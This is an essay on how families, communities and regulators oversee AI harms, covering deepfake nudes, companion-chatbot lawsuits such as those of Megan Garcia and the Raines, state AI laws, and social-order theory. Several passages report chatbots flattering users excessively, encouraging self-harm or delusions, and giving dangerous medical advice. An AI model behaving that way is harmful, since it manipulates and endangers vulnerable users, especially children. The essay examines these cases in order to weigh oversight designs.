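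It still depends on informal oversight, because only the person in the picture, or somebody acting for her, can make the request. If the image is circulating in a group chat she doesn't belong to, a classmate has to tell her first. The Act punishes publication, so a boy who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself hasn't broken it.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). If the ban works, these tools will produce no images for anyone to report, but someone still has to find the apps, which can reappear under new names or operate from abroad.

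### People whom nobody is watching over

A parents' group looks after its own children and has no particular reason to protect a boy at another school whose mother works nights, or an Australian patient whose data an AI agent might reach. Users who campaign for a chatbot they love have even less reason to think about the people it harms. A rule that binds the company covers all these people, including those who never complain.

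Informal oversight also weakens over time. Munger's rebukes reduced racist abuse on Twitter for only a few weeks, and a milder form of ChatGPT's flattery continued for months after the public outcry ended. Regulation can require a yearly audit that takes place even after public anger has faded.

But laws can be weakened too. Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's legislators cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the act also became law shortly after a White House order to challenge state AI laws in court and reduce federal broadband funding. Parents who get a law passed may have to keep defending it against companies that can afford full-time lobbyists.

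### What communities do better

Regulators would be poor substitutes for people who know a child or a place. An inspector would not have seen what was wrong with a maths puzzle about picking pineapples in Hawai'i, and would not know that a particular boy has stopped eating dinner. A friend can ask the boy about it without first showing that anyone has broken a rule.

Communities can move much faster than regulators. Within days of users' complaints, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, whereas California's first companion chatbot law came almost 20 months after Sewell Setzer died.

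Communities can also respond to harms that lawmakers did not foresee. Lawmakers usually can't write rules for a harm until someone has suffered and described it. When people began to believe that chatbots had chosen them for a mission, no agency had a form for reporting it, but these people and their relatives could turn to the Human Line Project.

### What regulation costs and where it fails

Formal regulation, like informal oversight, often starts because people are outraged. Australia's government had a chance to act before the Medicare breach, but its National AI Plan relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise regulators. The government had also dropped its own proposal for an expert advisory body, as *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) pointed out three months before the breach. In November 2026,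 the government announced a dedicated regulator, with penalties for companies that refuse independent checks or don't report security incidents quickly.

A regulator also needs people who understand the systems. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for such people. One agency left a warning from OpenAI in a public inbox for a day and a half. More reports won't make anyone safer unless the agency receiving them has staff to read them.

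Unclear rules raise companies' legal costs, which small companies can least afford. SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may still be unsure which general-purpose products count as companions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, which reduces these costs, but developers must still deal with three sets of officials.

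Rules can also do harm. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to judge a removal request, and civil liberties groups have warned that platforms may take down lawful pictures to be safe. Reliable age checks would make SB 243 easier to enforce, but adults might have to prove who they are before talking to a chatbot about their health. A teenager blocked from one company's chatbot may also move to another whose owners ignore California law.

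### From Megan Garcia's complaint to a law

Megan Garcia's case shows how one family's complaint can reach a legislature. In October 2024, eight months after Sewell's death, she sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida, arguing that its chatbot was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. On the day the case became public, Character.AI announced new safety measures, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline and a notice after an hour's use. In December, after two Texas families had also sued, it introduced a separate model for under-18s.

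The company and its co-defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing in part that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was defective. The ruling meant that the company might have to produce internal documents and defend its design before a jury, which parents could not have forced it to do by complaining. It did not establish that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

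Garcia also took her case to politicians. She appeared beside Steve Padilla, the California state senator who wrote SB 243, while the bill was going through the legislature, StateScoop reported. On 16 September 2025 she testified to the US Senate. By then the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to supply information about how their companion chatbots affect children.

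Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla highlighted the right the law gives families to sue. Sixteen days after the signing, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Its stated reasons included news reports and questions from regulators. The settlement in principle followed in January 2026.

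The order of events can't show how much Garcia contributed, because the Texas families, journalists and other bereaved parents were pressing the company and legislators over the same months. But formal bodies were probably decisive at the steps where Character.AI had most to lose. The company made modest changes when Garcia went public, and made a drastic one after a court, a federal agency and a state had all taken an interest.

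The resulting law also only partly fits her son's case. The crisis referral might have helped Sewell, but the regular reminder that the chatbot is artificial probably wouldn't have, since he had told his mother that it was "just an AI bot".

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, so the company had warnings that his parents never saw. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls the month after the suit, and a year later California named a law after Adam.

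On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. An attorney general can bring such a case without having been personally harmed, and can seek changes that protect residents who have never complained.

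### Three theories of how they fit together

The sociologist Albert Hunter (1985), in *Private, Parochial and Public Social Orders*, described three levels at which people keep order. At the private level, family and friends can give or withhold affection and respect. The parochial level consists of neighbours, schools, shops and churches. The public level consists of police and other agencies from outside the neighbourhood. For the boy with the AI girlfriend, the private level would be his mother, the parochial level would be his school and the parents' WhatsApp group, and the public level would be the attorney general.

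Hunter argued that each level has limits and can't simply replace the others. The criminologists Robert Bursik and Harold Grasmick later used his levels to argue that a neighbourhood's safety depends partly on outside resources such as police attention and city services. María Vélez (2001) found some support for this in a survey of 60 neighbourhoods in three American metropolitan areas. People were less likely to be victims of crime where residents had stronger ties to the police and local government, and the difference was greatest in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

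The survey was cross-sectional, so safety may lead to better relations with the police rather than the other way round. Block and Skogan also found that abused women in Chicago fared no better in neighbourhoods with more influence at city hall. Still, Vélez's finding points to a gap in the oversight of AI. Residents can ring a police officer or a councillor about trouble on a street corner, but few parents would know which official to ring about a chatbot.

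Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite were more concerned with what happens after someone reports a problem. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they warned that regulators who deal with the same companies for years may start to go easy on them. They proposed giving citizens' groups three powers: access to the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations with companies, and the right to sue a company if the regulator won't.

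A company that stood to save $10 million by ignoring a safety rule could easily afford favours worth $1 million, such as a future job, for an official who overlooked the violation. But if a citizens' group has the same information as the official and can sue, the company has to win over the group as well. If other groups can replace one that is won over, the company may have to keep paying indefinitely.

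The American frontier laws give citizens' groups almost no formal power. Incident reports are confidential, the public has no reserved seat, and only the attorney general can enforce the laws in court. SB 243 lets injured people sue, but not groups. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system, but only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it to the AI Office.

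It isn't obvious which group should get the seat. Common Sense Media has expertise but takes money from OpenAI. The campaigners for GPT-4o were also a group of concerned users, but they would have asked for fewer safeguards in some conversations. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role, which helps prevent corruption but doesn't settle who should represent a lonely 15-year-old.

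In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied how fishermen, farmers and herders share resources without ruining them. She found that the most durable arrangements for large resources were nested, with small groups handling everyday matters inside larger bodies. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers along each irrigation canal watch one another's water use and elect officials, who for centuries have met weekly as a court to settle disputes.

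Oversight of AI might be nested, with each level passing up only the problems it couldn't handle. Parents would deal with midnight phone use, and schools would set homework rules. School districts could combine reports about the same app, and a state or the EU would deal with the company.

A group of farmers can restrain a member who takes too much water because he needs his neighbours and helped choose the people who will judge him. A parents' group lacks this influence over an AI company, which isn't a member and hardly needs the group. A nested arrangement for AI therefore needs a government, because the company has to answer to at least one level of the arrangement.

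### Who ends up doing the work

Praise for community oversight can be used to give families work that companies should do. David Garland (1996), a sociologist of punishment, used the word "responsibilization" for governments' efforts to make citizens and businesses share the work of controlling crime. AI companies can similarly shift responsibility to users and families. In its defence against the Raines, OpenAI attributed Adam's death to his misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms didn't allow under-18s to use it without a parent's consent.

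Xie and Cullen expect that educating people to oversee AI will cost less than rules and audits. It might cost governments less, but someone still has to spend the time. In an invented example, a million families who each spent an hour a month checking a chatbot's settings and conversations would spend 12 million hours a year. That is about 67 times the 180,000 hours that a company's safety team of 100 people would work at 1,800 hours each. The company could need less time because it has to make each repair only once for all the families.

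The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, that is nearly always the company, which can change the model and may already have software that detects the danger. Parents may well be the ones who can most cheaply stop their son from using a chatbot at two in the morning, although a default time limit would help them.

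Medicine bottles are a precedent for dividing the work between regulators and families. American law has required child-resistant caps on many medicines since the early 1970s. Gregory Rodgers (1996) estimated that the caps on prescription drugs had cut young children's deaths from these drugs by about 45% compared with the number expected without the caps. Parents still had to close the bottle and keep it out of reach, but they no longer had to watch every bottle all the time.

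Some parents will object that the law can also take too much control from them. A mother who has discussed chatbot use with her 17-year-old may not want a state to decide how long he can use one. Adam's Law partly addresses this by setting a default limit that parents can adjust. The family stays in charge, but the child's safety doesn't depend on a parent finding the right setting.

The worry about shifting responsibility is strongest where a company can ignore a warning. Legislators could require companies to answer any report of serious harm to a child within a fixed time, and to tell a regulator what they changed or why they changed nothing. A parent would still have to notice the harm and report it, but would no longer have to campaign to get a reply.
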